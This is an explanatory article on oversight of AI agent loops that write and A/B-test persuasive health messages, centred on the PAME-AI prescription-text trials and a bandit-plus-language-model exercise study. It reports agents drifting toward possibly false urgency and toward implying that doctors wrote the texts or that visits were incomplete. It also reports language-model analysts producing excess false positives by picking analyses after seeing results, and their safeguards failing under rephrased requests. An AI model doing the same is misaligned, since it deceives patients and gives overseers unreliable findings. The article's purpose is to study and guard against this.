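# AI agents that write, test and refine persuasive messages, and how to oversee them

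## How a loop that writes, tests and rewrites messages works

Many pharmacies, charities, shops and election campaigns test the wording of a message before sending it to large numbers of people. In an A/B test, they send two or more versions to random groups, count how many people in each group respond, and keep the version that did best. Until recently, people wrote the versions and decided what to try next. Language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do both. An agent pipeline is one or more language models with tools and instructions that carry out a series of steps. Here, they write messages, analyse how recipients responded, and write again. For example, *PAME-AI* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that studied a trial of prescription reminders and wrote new messages for the next trial.

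A loop of this kind favours whatever wording gets the most response, and sometimes that wording misleads readers or exploits their weaknesses, although nobody asked for it to. How this happens, and how much a human reviewer can do about it, depends on what the loop measures, how it chooses between messages and where it stores what it has learned.

### One round

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants more patients to collect their refills. Its staff first choose an outcome metric, the measured response that the loop is meant to raise. They could count clicks on the link in the text message, collected prescriptions, or (with much more difficulty) patients who take the medicine. Clicks come in fast and are easy to count, so the click-through rate, the share of people shown a message who click its link, is a tempting choice. Luo and colleagues had records of clicks, log-ins, opt-outs and redeemed prescriptions,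 and their paper's main result is a click-through rate.

A language model then writes the variants, which are different wordings of a message that the loop tests against each other. Models are useful here because there are so many possible messages. Luo and colleagues calculate that a message with ten attributes, such as urgency, and three levels of each has 59,049 possible versions, while conventional trials usually compare fewer than ten.

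The next step is pre-deployment review, in which a person approves or rejects each message before recipients see it. A design can omit this step, or also involve people at other steps. In PAME-AI, people checked the questions the agents proposed to ask of the data, validated the hypotheses and advised on message design.

Software then randomly assigns recipients to variants. The groups differ only by chance, so a large difference in response can be attributed to the wording. A round doesn't have to include everyone. The agent in *A/B Agent* (2026), which tunes recommendation systems through live tests, ran each round on 10% of real traffic and compared it with a control group of the same size.

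Whoever analyses the data can bias the measurement by looking at the results first and then picking the comparison that makes a favourite message look good. To prevent this, *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) requires the agent to fix its whole analysis of a batch before it sees who got which treatment and how they responded. The results may change only the analysis of later batches.

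The pipeline then draws lessons from the trial. In one human-run trial, NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, sent women one of two reminders to schedule a mammogram. According to Knowable Magazine's *Rapid experiments to improve health-care delivery*, nearly twice as many did so after the 76-word version as after the old 155-word one. The obvious lesson is that shorter reminders work better, and the hospital's researchers quickly apply what they learn to all their messages. In an agent pipeline, a language model writes the lesson down, and the same model or another one uses it to write the next set of variants. The lesson always goes beyond the data, because it covers texts that nobody has written yet. The pipeline still can't replace the trial with general knowledge. *Beyond One-shot* (Luo, Agarwal and Gao, 2026) found that leading models without trial data failed to predict which messages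 would succeed.

### Exploitation, exploration and bandits

In each new round, the loop has to divide its recipients between exploitation and exploration. Exploitation means using, or closely building on, the messages that have worked best so far, while exploration means trying messages whose effects are uncertain in order to learn about them.

Suppose message A gets 12 clicks from 100 people and message B gets 10 from 100. Chance could easily account for the difference. If we assume that before the test every click rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely for each message (a uniform prior), then after the test each message's true click rate has a beta distribution. Its parameters are the clicks plus one and the non-clicks plus one, which gives 13 and 89 for A, and 11 and 91 for B. The two distributions overlap a great deal, and the probability that A's true rate is higher than B's is about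 0.67, or two in three. A pharmacy that sent everybody A from then on would run a one-in-three risk of having settled on the worse message without ever finding out.

A bandit is an algorithm that shifts recipients towards better-performing options while still testing the others. It is named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts can learn about each one only by playing it. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists online advertising among the common uses of bandits.

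Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933 and grew out of clinical trials, is one of the oldest bandit methods. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) describe it in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*. For each new recipient, the algorithm draws one random value from A's curve and one from B's. Each value is a plausible click rate given the data so far, and the recipient gets the message with the higher draw. The chance that A's draw is higher equals the probability that A is the better message, so A goes to about two thirds of the next recipients and B to about a third. Their clicks then update the curves. If both messages kept their click rates until each had gone to 1,000 people, with 120 clicks for A and 100 for B, the probability that A is better would be about 92%, and B would go to about one recipient in thirteen.

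Russo and colleagues compare this with a greedy rule, which always picks the option with the highest estimated success rate so far. In their example, three options succeed 90, 80 and 70% of the time. If the 70% option succeeds on its first two tries, the greedy rule keeps choosing it, because its estimate settles near 70% while the estimates for the untried options stay at the initial 50%.

New messages can get a lot of traffic under Thompson sampling. If a designer adds a message C that nobody has received yet and gives it a uniform prior, its draw can land anywhere between 0 and 100%. It therefore beats both A and B about 86 times in 100, and most of the next few recipients get the message with the least data behind it. A designer who knows that click rates tend to be near 10% can reduce this early traffic by giving C a narrower prior. But the bandit can only get data on new wording by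 sending it to real people, so a reviewer who waits for the results acts after those people have received it.

A pipeline could instead let the language model choose the message. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) tested agents that had 50 rounds to delegate work to one of two peers, one better than the other. Over 30 runs, the agents tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds, and frequently it was the worse one. A standard bandit rule on the same task mostly chose the better peer but still tried the other occasionally. This is a fair reason to leave the choice of message to a separate rule, although choosing a peer is a different task.

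### Where the loop keeps what it has learned

The pipeline sends different messages after a few rounds because some part of it has changed. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) distinguishes changes to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from changes to the text the model reads before it answers. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) adds changes to the agent's tools and to the way its parts fit together. For a message loop, the rule that selects variants should be listed separately, since it can learn while the model stays the same. The field study of health messages in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) included both a condition in which the language model read a record of earlier messages and ratings and one in which a bandit learned from the ratings while the model learned nothing.

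Lessons stored as text are the easiest to check. A person can open the file, read that short reminders work and that patients respond to deadlines, and delete the second lesson. But the file doesn't show how the model will apply a lesson, and an innocent instruction can have harmful results. In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly refine tweets for more engagement, without changing the models' weights. No one asked for toxic tweets, but toxicity rose over the rewrites in 76% of runs with GPT-4 and 85% with Llama 3.1. It rose in 55% of runs with GPT-3.5, not far from the 50% expected by chance. These are old models, and toxicity is not the same as manipulation.

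A selection rule can be little more than a table of counts. For messages A and B, the table holds four numbers, the clicks and non-clicks for each message, and anyone can use them to work out how the next recipients will be split between the two. An overseer can also cap a message's share of recipients or set it to zero. But the table doesn't explain the counts. If a message with a false deadline is ahead, the table shows its lead but not the reason for it.

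Changes to a model's weights are much harder to inspect. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so that outputs scoring high on a reward become more likely, but no text records what the model learned. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes such knowledge as hard to audit, hard to delete and expensive to update. In practice, an overseer compares outputs from before and after training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a chatbot partly to earn "Love" reactions from users. The version trained most strongly for those reactions began to overuse the phrase "bye, sending love!", and the share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. An overseer can count a phrase once somebody has noticed it, but somebody would have to think of looking for a habit such as slightly overstating deadlines, which would also be stored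 in the weights.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is changing what people believe or do, by honest or dishonest means. Manipulation is influence that works by getting round a person's judgement. Deception is causing a false belief, by a false statement or by a true one that misleads. Suppose the pharmacy's plain reminder reads "Your refill is ready to collect", the patient's present supply runs out on Friday, and the pharmacy holds refills for 14 days. A model could rewrite the reminder in these ways:

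- Honest persuasion: "Your refill is ready; collect it by Friday and you won't miss a dose."
- Manipulation: "Your refill is ready; think what it would do to your family if you fell ill because you left it here."
- Deception: "Your refill is ready; we can only hold it until 6 p.m. today."

The Friday message gives the patient a true reason to consider. The family message makes no false claim but works through guilt and fear. The 6 p.m. message is both false and manipulative, because the invented deadline rushes the patient into deciding without considering whether today is convenient. A true sentence could mislead in a similar way. "We return uncollected refills to stock" is accurate, but a patient who reads it on the first day may well conclude that only hours remain.

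Definitions of persuasion differ. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses it as the umbrella term for rational persuasion and manipulation, with deception as a special case of manipulation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reserves the word for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, which would exclude the 6 p.m. message. The broad sense suits a loop better, because the loop counts a click the same way whichever sentence produced it.

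Manipulation is the most disputed of the three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, sorts most theories into those that see it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. It also covers philosophers who think no definition can fit every case. Guilt trips and nagging are often open, including the guilt trip in the family message, which is a problem for an influential theory that defines manipulation as hidden influence. Framing is also hard to classify. Patients seem more willing to have an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% fatality rate, and a surgeon has to mention one of the figures first. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound health evidence and also shames the client.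 Two careful reviewers could both understand the same reminder correctly and still disagree about whether it is manipulative.

Intent is the part of the dispute over manipulation that is hardest to apply to a loop. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists intent as one of four dimensions, alongside incentives, covertness and harm, and some theories require it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry considers an algorithm that tries variations of an interface and keeps those that increase a target behaviour. The resulting interface could have features we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One answer is that this isn't manipulation because there was no intent, and another is that manipulation never required intent. The philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the influence gives them reasons, which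 fits a loop that optimizes for clicks fairly well. Defining manipulation by how the message works has a practical advantage for oversight, because the patient who rushes out before 6 p.m. is equally misled whether a marketer or an algorithm chose the sentence.

### What the metric leaves out

The outcome metric records whether people responded, but not why. Suppose A, with its 12 clicks, is the 6 p.m. message and B, with its 10, is the Friday message. The bandit still sends A, with its false deadline, to about two thirds of the next recipients. The short mammogram reminder presumably won because it was easier to read, but the booking figures would look the same if it had won by frightening people. *Dark Patterns*, an article in *Communications of the ACM* about tricky interface design, points out that a smaller "Sponsored" label on a search advertisement might raise its click-through rate,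 and that designers who follow their tests closely can arrive at such a label without meaning to trick anyone. The article recommends adding a metric for long-term effects, such as how many users stay, and asking why each winning design won. In a message loop, somebody has to try to answer that question from the wording itself, before the message goes out or at least before its success shapes the next round. With a pipeline like PAME-AI, they have to do this for twenty new messages at a time.

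## Prescription text messages: agents that read one trial and write the next

PAME-AI completed this loop once with real patients. A messaging platform was already texting people after a doctor's visit to tell them about a new prescription, with a link to the details. Luo and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University gave language-model agents the records of a trial of 13 such texts, then ran a second trial of messages the agents had written. In June 2026 some of the same researchers published a larger follow-up, *Beyond One-shot*. The agents' best message got many more clicks than the standard one, and the statistical evidence for that is strong, but it is much less clear whether the message was true.

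### Four layers of agents

The pipeline has four layers, called data, information, knowledge and wisdom after a scheme in information science. All of them ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. They differ in their instructions and inputs.

Data agents write and run code that checks the raw records. Each row is a patient, and the columns include age, medication, the message the patient received and what the patient did next. The agents report how many patients and messages there are and where values are missing. They are instructed not to compare the messages.

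Information agents use the records and those reports to calculate statistics, such as the click rate of each message or the difference between weekdays and weekends. Each of their tasks specifies a subset of the data, the conditions, the variable of interest and the calculation. The results can include p-values and confidence intervals, but the agents may not explain them or give advice.

A knowledge agent gets one hypothesis at a time, for example that personalised reminders get more people to pick up prescriptions than generic ones. It collects theoretical reasons for the hypothesis and the relevant calculations, requests any missing ones from the information layer, and gives the hypothesis a support score between 0 and 1. It passes all of this on, with a record of where each piece came from. The wisdom agent then combines the supported claims with the model's existing knowledge of persuasion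 and writes the messages. For each message, it must give a rationale, a prediction of how well the message will do, and a list of possible risks.

This setup is easier to check than a single model that reads a spreadsheet and returns twenty texts. Luo and colleagues report that each message traces back to two to four knowledge claims, so someone who dislikes a message can look up the claims behind it and the calculations behind those claims. They also report that claims with a support score above 0.8 backed 94% of the design decisions. But the score also comes from a language model, so this figure shows only that the wisdom agent mostly used claims that the knowledge agent rated highly.

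### What the agents learned from the first trial

The first trial tested 13 messages across 444,691 patient encounters, or about 34,000 per message. Behavioural experts had designed the messages with a chatbot, according to Luo and colleagues' follow-up. The default read "Hi, it's Dr. Kristen Johnson's office. Review your Rx details here:", where "Rx" means prescription and the doctor's name is presumably a placeholder. Most of the others used a psychological idea. One told patients that most people found this useful, another that their future self would thank them, and a third called the review the "final step from your visit". One message, labelled "simplification", had the same text as the default, so the trial compared only 12 different texts.

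One of the agents' high-confidence lessons was that urgency works better than social proof (telling people what others do) in healthcare. The trial had 34,000 patients per message, enough that even a one-percentage-point gap between two texts is unlikely to be chance. But the lesson compares two kinds of text, and the trial had too few examples of either to give it much support. Only one message clearly used social proof. The closest to urgency was a message that asked patients to review the information "While it's fresh", although one could also count "New prescription details require your review" or a message that ended "View now".

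The knowledge agent's prompt had also included this question from the start, listing as a sample topic whether urgency-based messages systematically outperform social proof. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that working on predefined hypotheses limits what the agents can discover. Those hypotheses may also have made the agents more likely to draw some lessons than others.

The knowledge agent also concluded that "healthcare anxiety constructively channels into action" when a message stresses reviewing the prescription immediately. The records contain demographics, medical details, timing and what patients did, but no measure of anxiety, so the agent must have added the emotional explanation from theory or from the model's general knowledge. The explanation could be right, but it creates a risk of manipulation because an agent in a later round could take it as advice to make patients anxious.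 Since the pipeline stores its lessons as text, a reviewer could find this one and delete it.

Some of the numbers attached to the lessons are also hard to interpret. According to one design rule, messages that combined a doctor's authority with a task to complete were 1.7 times as effective as messages with a single strategy. If that refers to click rates, the effect is surprisingly large, because the best message in the second trial got only 1.29 times the click rate of the worst.

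### Twenty new messages

The wisdom agent's task was to write messages that would do better than the default or suit particular groups of patients. Its instructions allowed it to combine psychological triggers but banned loss framing and "misleading urgency", such as "expire soon". It wrote 20 messages and labelled 15 of them exploitation and 5 exploration.

Exploitation meant combining well-supported findings from the first trial with established psychology. Exploration meant using weakly supported findings, less tested theories or new combinations of familiar ones. Luo and colleagues chose more exploitation because a poor message could affect patients' health. The labels are quite loose, though, since "Final step from your visit" counts as exploitation while the similar "One step left" counts as exploration.

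The "Final step" message is almost a copy of one from the first trial. The agent removed the words "'s office" after the doctor's name and the colon at the end. Similar changes run through the whole set, and a simple count of the wording shows them:

| Wording | First trial (13 messages) | New messages in the second trial (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Names the doctor without mentioning the office | 1 | 16 |
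| Suggests that a step remains or the visit is incomplete | 1 | 6 |
| Uses a word for time or speed, such as "now", "today", "quick" or "fresh" | 2 | 5 |

Without "'s office", a text that begins "Dr. Kristen Johnson:" reads as though the doctor had written it, and one of the new messages goes further with "Dr. Kristen Johnson requests". Nobody instructed the agents to suggest that doctors were texting their patients in person. The change isn't sinister in itself, since it saves space and the agents had concluded that short messages and authority both worked. The suggestion that the visit was incomplete also spread, from one message to six. This is normal in a loop that builds on past success, and it means any inaccuracy in the original message would have spread too.

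### The second trial

Three of the 20 new messages did not pass the partner's review. The other 17 went into the second trial with three messages from the first trial: the default, "New prescription details require your review", and the original "Final step" text. The second trial covered 74,908 patient encounters. It assigned patients to these 20 messages at random, without using a bandit algorithm to shift patients towards the better-performing ones.

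Luo and colleagues report that three new messages did significantly better than the default. All three open with "Dr. Kristen Johnson:" and came from the exploitation group. The last column below is calculated as if each message went to the same number of patients, about 3,745.

| Rest of the message | Click-through rate | Lead over the default | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New Rx info needs quick review" | 68.76% | 7.49 points | 6.8 |
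| "Final step from your visit - review prescription" | 65.72% | 4.45 points | 4.0 |
| "Review prescription to complete your visit" | 63.55% | 2.28 points | 2.0 |
| (Default) | 61.27% | | |

The standard error measures how much two groups tend to differ by chance alone. For two groups of *n* people with click rates *p* and *q*, the standard error of the difference is the square root of [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / *n*. With 0.6876, 0.6127 and 3,745, it is about 1.1 percentage points. The top message's lead of 7.49 points is 6.8 times as large, and chance practically never produces a gap like that between two equally good messages. If some patients had more than one encounter, the true standard error would be a little larger, but the lead would still be too large to attribute to chance.

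Some messages in the trial did clearly worse than the default. The best message's click rate was 28.9% higher than the worst one's, which puts the worst at about 53.3%, eight points below the default. The worst message therefore lowered the click rate among the patients who received it by more than the best message raised it among its own recipients.

### Why the best of twenty looks better than it is

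The evidence for the third message in the table is weaker. By the usual convention, a difference is significant if two equally good messages would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which requires a difference of about two standard errors. The message's lead of 2.28 points just meets this standard. But the trial compared 19 messages with the default, so even if all 20 were equally good, chance alone would produce about one significant difference on average (19 × 0.05 = 0.95), in either direction.

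The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. That gives about 0.26% for each one, so a message needs a lead of roughly three standard errors, or 3.4 points in this trial. The first two messages meet that threshold, but the third, "Review prescription to complete your visit", does not. It may still be better than the default, but the trial doesn't establish that, and a pipeline that stores it as a proven winner would be relying on a result that could well be noise.

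Even a message that passes the test will probably have a slightly lower click rate the next time. An observed click rate is the true rate plus or minus some luck, so whoever picks the highest of 20 observed rates tends to pick a message that was lucky as well as good. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose all 20 messages had a true click rate of 63% and each went to 3,745 patients. The observed rates would scatter around 63% with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, and the highest would on average be near 64.5%, an apparent lead of about 1.5 points for a message that is no better than the others.

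In this trial the winner's curse is probably mild. Luck alone would have put about three points between the best and worst messages, and the actual gap was around 15, so most of the variation came from the wording. Luck probably accounts for less than one point of the winner's lead. The curse would be much stronger for a small pharmacy chain that tested 20 messages on 100 patients each. Each message's measured result would have a standard deviation of nearly five points, and the best of 20 equally good messages would typically seem about nine points better than it was.

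In a follow-up with more data, Luo and colleagues report 248,448 patient visits for the second stage, with a click-through rate of 69.8% for the best message, 6.5 percentage points above the baseline. If those visits were again spread evenly over 20 messages, the lead is about 11 standard errors. However, the follow-up starts from the same first trial and has 17 new messages, as before, so it's probably the same second trial with more visits added rather than an independent repeat. If so, the same patients' clicks were used both to pick the winner and to estimate how good it is. An independent estimate would need a new trial with just the winner and the default.

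*Beyond One-shot* also compares two ways of designing messages, experts with a chatbot in the first stage and agents with analytical tools in the second, and concludes that the agents produced better ones. The agents did improve on the default, but they could learn from the results of a trial with 444,691 encounters, while the experts wrote their messages before that trial took place. A fairer test would give the same results to a team of people and ask them for 17 messages too. Models without trial data failed to predict the winners, which also suggests that the data mattered, and Luo and colleagues themselves conclude that the value came from the data and not from general reasoning.

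Luo and colleagues note that human experts have a poor record of predicting which health messages will work. If neither experts nor models can predict this, a reviewer can't save effort by concentrating on the likely winners, because any of the 20 messages could become the one that most patients receive and the example for writing the next 20.

### Did the prescription need a quick review?

The winning text says that new prescription information "needs quick review". A busy patient could take "quick" to mean that the review won't take long, which is useful to know and probably true, or that they should do it soon. Luo and colleagues seem to have the second meaning at least partly in mind, since they list the message under "conciseness with urgency".

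The word "needs" is also a claim. The message was accurate if the patient had to confirm a pharmacy or check a price before anyone would fill the prescription. But if the doctor had already sent the prescription to a pharmacy and the patient could collect the medicine without responding to the text, no review was needed. PAME-AI doesn't explain what happened to patients who never clicked, so it doesn't show which was the case.

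The same goes for "Final step from your visit" and "Review prescription to complete your visit". Both suggest that the visit isn't over until the patient clicks. Luo and colleagues explain that the first uses people's motivation to finish what they have started, and that the second makes the request "feel like a natural part of healthcare workflow". These are honest reminders if the review was part of the workflow, but if it was optional, they create a false belief to get a click. That is deception in the sense used here, whether or not the law would call it that. A single text could reasonably be defended on the grounds that nobody takes "final step" so literally and that a patient who clicks loses only a few seconds. That defence is less convincing for a phrase that a platform might send to hundreds of thousands of people because it gets them to click.

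The answer could also differ between patients. Someone with a new antibiotic might have good reason to look at the details the same day. Someone whose doctor had just renewed a long-standing prescription might not, so the same sentence could be true for one patient and misleading for the other. A reviewer couldn't judge this from the wording alone and would have to know, for each kind of patient, what the link leads to and what happens if they don't click it.

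The paper attributes the winner's success partly to brevity, which would be a harmless explanation. It gives the message's length as 54 characters (it's actually 51), against 67 for the default. But an even shorter message, "Dr. Kristen Johnson: New prescription - review", wasn't among the three that did significantly better, and the second-placed message was slightly longer than the default. So something other than length probably helped, and "needs quick" is an obvious candidate. The trial can't confirm that either, because the messages differ in several ways at once. A further trial could compare the winner with "New Rx info to review", which is the same message without the pressure. If both did equally well, the platform could drop the questionable words without making the message less effective.

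### Clicks and everything else

The headline results of the second trial are all click rates, although the platform also recorded log-ins, opt-outs and redeemed prescriptions. For the first trial, Luo and colleagues say that the share of people who then logged in was stable within each type of message. They don't report how the new messages affected opt-outs or redeemed prescriptions, and they acknowledge that the evaluation covers only short-term engagement.

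In a group of 3,745 patients, a lead of 7.49 percentage points means about 280 more people clicked. The message did real good if many of them would otherwise have forgotten their medicine, but it mostly interrupted their day if they would have collected it anyway. The click rate is the same in both cases, but redemption records could show which one happened.

Opt-outs would give some warning that people find messages pushy or misleading. A patient who hurries to open a text and finds nothing urgent may opt out, and may then miss a text that matters. The main question in *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging* (2025), a case study of a tax-filing app, was whether automated messaging could get users to act earlier with fewer opt-outs.

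Rare events are hard to measure in a trial with so many messages. Suppose 1% of patients opt out after the default text and 1.5% after a pushier one. With 3,745 patients in each group, that difference is about two standard errors, so the trial would detect it only about half the time, even without a correction for multiple comparisons. With the 12,000 or so patients per message in the follow-up, it would be about 3.5 standard errors. So if a trial of the smaller size found no significant rise in opt-outs, that would be weak evidence that a message was harmless. It would make sense to combine all the messages that share a doubtful feature, such as the six that suggest an incomplete visit, and compare their opt-outs with those of the rest.

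### What people reviewed

People checked the PAME-AI agents' questions and hypotheses, yet *Beyond One-shot* says the AI extracted its principles from the first trial "autonomously". Both can be true if people approved the questions and left the agents to find the answers, but the two descriptions give different impressions of how much people checked.

The partner, presumably the organisation that runs the platform, reviewed the messages before patients received them, and rejected these three:

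- "From Dr. Kristen Johnson: Review your prescription when you're ready"
- "Dr. Kristen Johnson's office: Can you review prescription details? Tap below"
- "Dr. Kristen Johnson: One step left - review your prescription"

Luo and colleagues give no reasons for removing these messages. They say in one place that the partner's review removed them, and in another they call them "underperforming". No patient had received the messages yet, so "underperforming" can only be a prediction or an opinion.

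The reviewers' choices are hard to explain if they were checking for honesty. The first message they rejected is the only one of the 20 that tells patients to take their time, yet they approved "complete your visit today", which puts more pressure on patients than anything in the first trial. If they objected to "One step left" because it might be untrue, they should also have objected to "Final step from your visit", which they approved. They may have had other good reasons, such as tone, brand or how the texts look on a phone. Without a record of those reasons, an outsider can't tell whether anyone considered if the messages were true, and the agents can learn only that these texts were rejected.

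The review also affected what the pipeline could learn. Reviewers removed one of the 15 exploitation messages and two of the five exploration messages, so only three of the 17 new texts in the trial used a less proven approach. Reviewers naturally find unfamiliar wording riskier. If they reject it more often in every round, the pipeline will keep producing messages similar to its earlier winners and repeating any faults they have.

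Keeping a better record would take little extra work. For each message, the reviewer could note which factual claims it makes, whether each is true for all the patients who will receive it, and why the message passed or failed. For "Final step from your visit", the reviewer would have to record whether it is in fact the final step for every recipient.

### The agent as analyst

After the second trial, Luo and colleagues concluded that urgency and task completion "consistently outperform" social proof in healthcare. None of the trial's 20 messages used social proof, so it can't have confirmed the comparison. Task completion also had mixed results. Six of the new messages suggested that the visit was incomplete, but only two of them were among the three reported winners. "COMPLETE your visit - review prescription" was not a winner, although it contains almost the same words as the third-place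 message. Researchers who look only for what the winners have in common can easily miss the losers that share it.

People often mistake chance differences for real effects, and an agent can do so much faster because it can run hundreds of analyses in the time a person needs for one. The PAME-AI agents looked at how messages performed by age, gender, place, medical condition, time and other factors, and one of their design rules mentions 23 tested contexts. Comparing the default with the 12 other messages in each context would take 276 comparisons. If the wording made no difference, about 14 of those would come out as significant at the usual 5% threshold. Each could become a plausible lesson, such as that older patients in cities respond to a certain phrase, and the wisdom agent would write messages based on it.

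The first trial contains a good test for this, because its default and "simplification" messages were identical. Any difference in their results, in any group of patients, is due to chance. An overseer could have the agents compare the two messages without telling them that the texts are the same. If the agents report which patients prefer simple language, their other insights need rechecking. Any message loop can include a duplicate for this purpose.

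*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* measured how often agents find effects that don't exist. An analyst can make a trial more precise by adjusting for things known about people beforehand, such as how much they bought last year, but there are many ways to do this and each gives a slightly different result. The researchers took real databases from shops, websites and sports and assigned an imaginary treatment at random, so there was no effect to find. Eleven language models each analysed 240 of these experiments. They had ten rounds to revise their analysis, seeing the estimated effect and the p-value each time, and then told a product team whether the effect was significant. They should have said yes about 5% of the time by chance, but they said yes in 11.1% of the experiments.

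In another version of the test, the data arrived in ten batches, and the models had to follow the paper's rule of fixing the analysis of each batch before seeing its results. False positives fell to 6.8%, close to the 7.5% for the models' first analysis, which they chose before seeing any results. The problem was selecting analyses after seeing their results. When the researchers ran all the analyses that the models had proposed under this rule on the complete data and reported the most significant, the rate rose again to between 8.8% and 12.1%, depending on the model.

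The rule works because, once the analysis is fixed, the only thing left to chance is who got which treatment. A bad prediction about a person is then as likely to count for the treatment as against it, so such errors cancel out on average. But an analyst who has already seen the results can pick the analysis in which the errors happen to favour one side.

Telling the agent to be careful is probably not enough. The same paper cites a study by Asher and colleagues, who found that language-model analysts have safeguards against hunting for significant results, but that these fail when someone rephrases the request. Researchers who study people have long addressed this problem with preregistration, publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and an analysis plan before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues for extending the practice to experiments in which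 the agents are the subjects. The practice also suits agents that do the analysis. Software can withhold the results until the plan is on file, which is easier to enforce with an agent than with a person, who may have already seen them.

Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, takes a slightly different approach. Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, let agents search for better ways to combine economic forecasts, kept a log of the search, and then tested the results on data the search hadn't used. The agents found methods that improved on the original study's benchmarks. But holding data back can make estimates less precise. In the experiments with ten batches, setting three aside for the search made the final confidence intervals 2 to 7% wider than making no adjustment at all. Fixing the analysis batch by batch made them 13 to 17%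 narrower, because every batch still counted towards the result. A message loop already works in rounds, so it could adopt the batch rule fairly easily.

A log is useful in either case, because a list of successful lessons doesn't show how many attempts it took to find them. PAME-AI records part of what is needed, namely the claims and calculations each message came from. A full log would also include the hypotheses that failed, the subgroups where the agents found nothing, and the messages that reviewers rejected, with reasons. A reader who sees that a lesson about older patients was the only success in 40 attempts will treat it differently from one the agents wrote down before the trial.

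These precautions make the lessons more accurate, but an accurate lesson can still be a bad one to follow. If false urgency gets more clicks, a well-run trial with a fixed analysis will show that more reliably than a sloppy one. The plan does at least have to specify which outcomes count. If a platform lists opt-outs and redeemed prescriptions in the plan before the trial, and sets how large a rise in opt-outs would disqualify a message, it can't decide afterwards to judge the message only on a 7-point gain in clicks.

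## Exercise messages: a bandit chooses the strategy, a language model writes the text

PAME-AI left both the choice of approach and the wording to language models. A trial at the University of Toronto tested a design in which a bandit picks one of four persuasion strategies and a language model writes a message that uses it. Two papers report on the trial, with the same participants and ratings. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the algorithms and most of the statistics. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* adds interviews and counts of which strategies each method chose.

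### Thirty days, four strategies, five conditions

The participants were mostly from the university, and their average age was about 22. They filled in questionnaires on days 1 and 30. On each of the 28 days in between, an app asked them about their mood, stress, confidence about exercising and similar things, and invited them to write a short note about their day. It then sent them one message encouraging them to be active, and they rated how helpful it was from 1 to 5.

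Each message used one of these strategies:

- self-monitoring, which asks people to notice and record their activity
- gain framing, which describes the benefits of exercise
- loss framing, which describes the harm of skipping it
- social comparison, which tells people how active others are

Every day, the app randomly assigned each participant to one of five conditions, so the same person received messages from different methods over the month. The language model was GPT-4 Turbo.

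| Condition | Chooses the strategy | Writes the text | Learns from ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance | Psychologists (one fixed text per strategy) | Nothing | 2.62 |
| Bandit only | Bandit | Psychologists (same texts) | Bandit | 2.76 |
| Model only | Model | Model | Nothing | 3.79 |
| Model with history | Model | Model | Possibly the model, through its prompt | 3.89 |
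| Bandit plus model | Bandit | Model | Bandit | 3.79 |

In the last condition, the hybrid, the bandit uses Thompson sampling to pick a strategy. The model receives that strategy, the participant's scores, the day's note and an instruction not to switch strategies. It writes a message, the app delivers it, and the participant's rating updates the bandit's estimate for that strategy. The model learns nothing from the exchange, and its next prompt includes neither the message nor the rating. The bandit pools ratings from all participants because one person would provide far too few.

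It is less clear what the model with history could learn. Song and colleagues describe a record of the last ten interactions, including ratings, but the prompt in their appendix provides at most five earlier messages and no ratings. With that prompt, the model could avoid repeating itself but couldn't tell which messages people had liked. Anyone overseeing such a system would need to see the model's actual input, because it determines whether there is a feedback loop.

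### What the ratings show

Of the 93 people who enrolled, 54 took part actively, and they rated 941 messages. Messages written by the model scored about a point higher than the fixed texts. The three conditions in which the model wrote the text had scores too similar to tell apart, so adding a bandit had no clear effect.

The one-point gap doesn't show that the model was more persuasive, or even that tailoring the messages helped. Song and colleagues point out that the model's messages were longer, which may have made them seem more personal. The fixed gain-framed text has 23 words, while the hybrid's published example of the same strategy has 58. The fixed texts also didn't reflect the notes people had just written. One participant complained in an interview, "I gave this whole message for like nothing." A fairer comparison would include fixed texts as long as the model's, and perhaps messages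 that the model wrote without seeing the note.

The bandit didn't clearly beat random choice either. With the fixed texts, its lead was 0.14 points, about one standard error. This isn't surprising, because each of the two bandits learned only from its own ratings, of which it had fewer than 200, or roughly 48 per strategy if it used them equally. Ratings varied so much that the standard error of the difference between two strategies would then be about a quarter of a point, about as large as gain framing's lead over self-monitoring (0.23 points after Song and colleagues adjusted for the condition and other factors). The bandits spread their messages fairly evenly over the four strategies. The researchers present this as systematic exploration, but the bandits may simply not have learned enough to favor any strategy.

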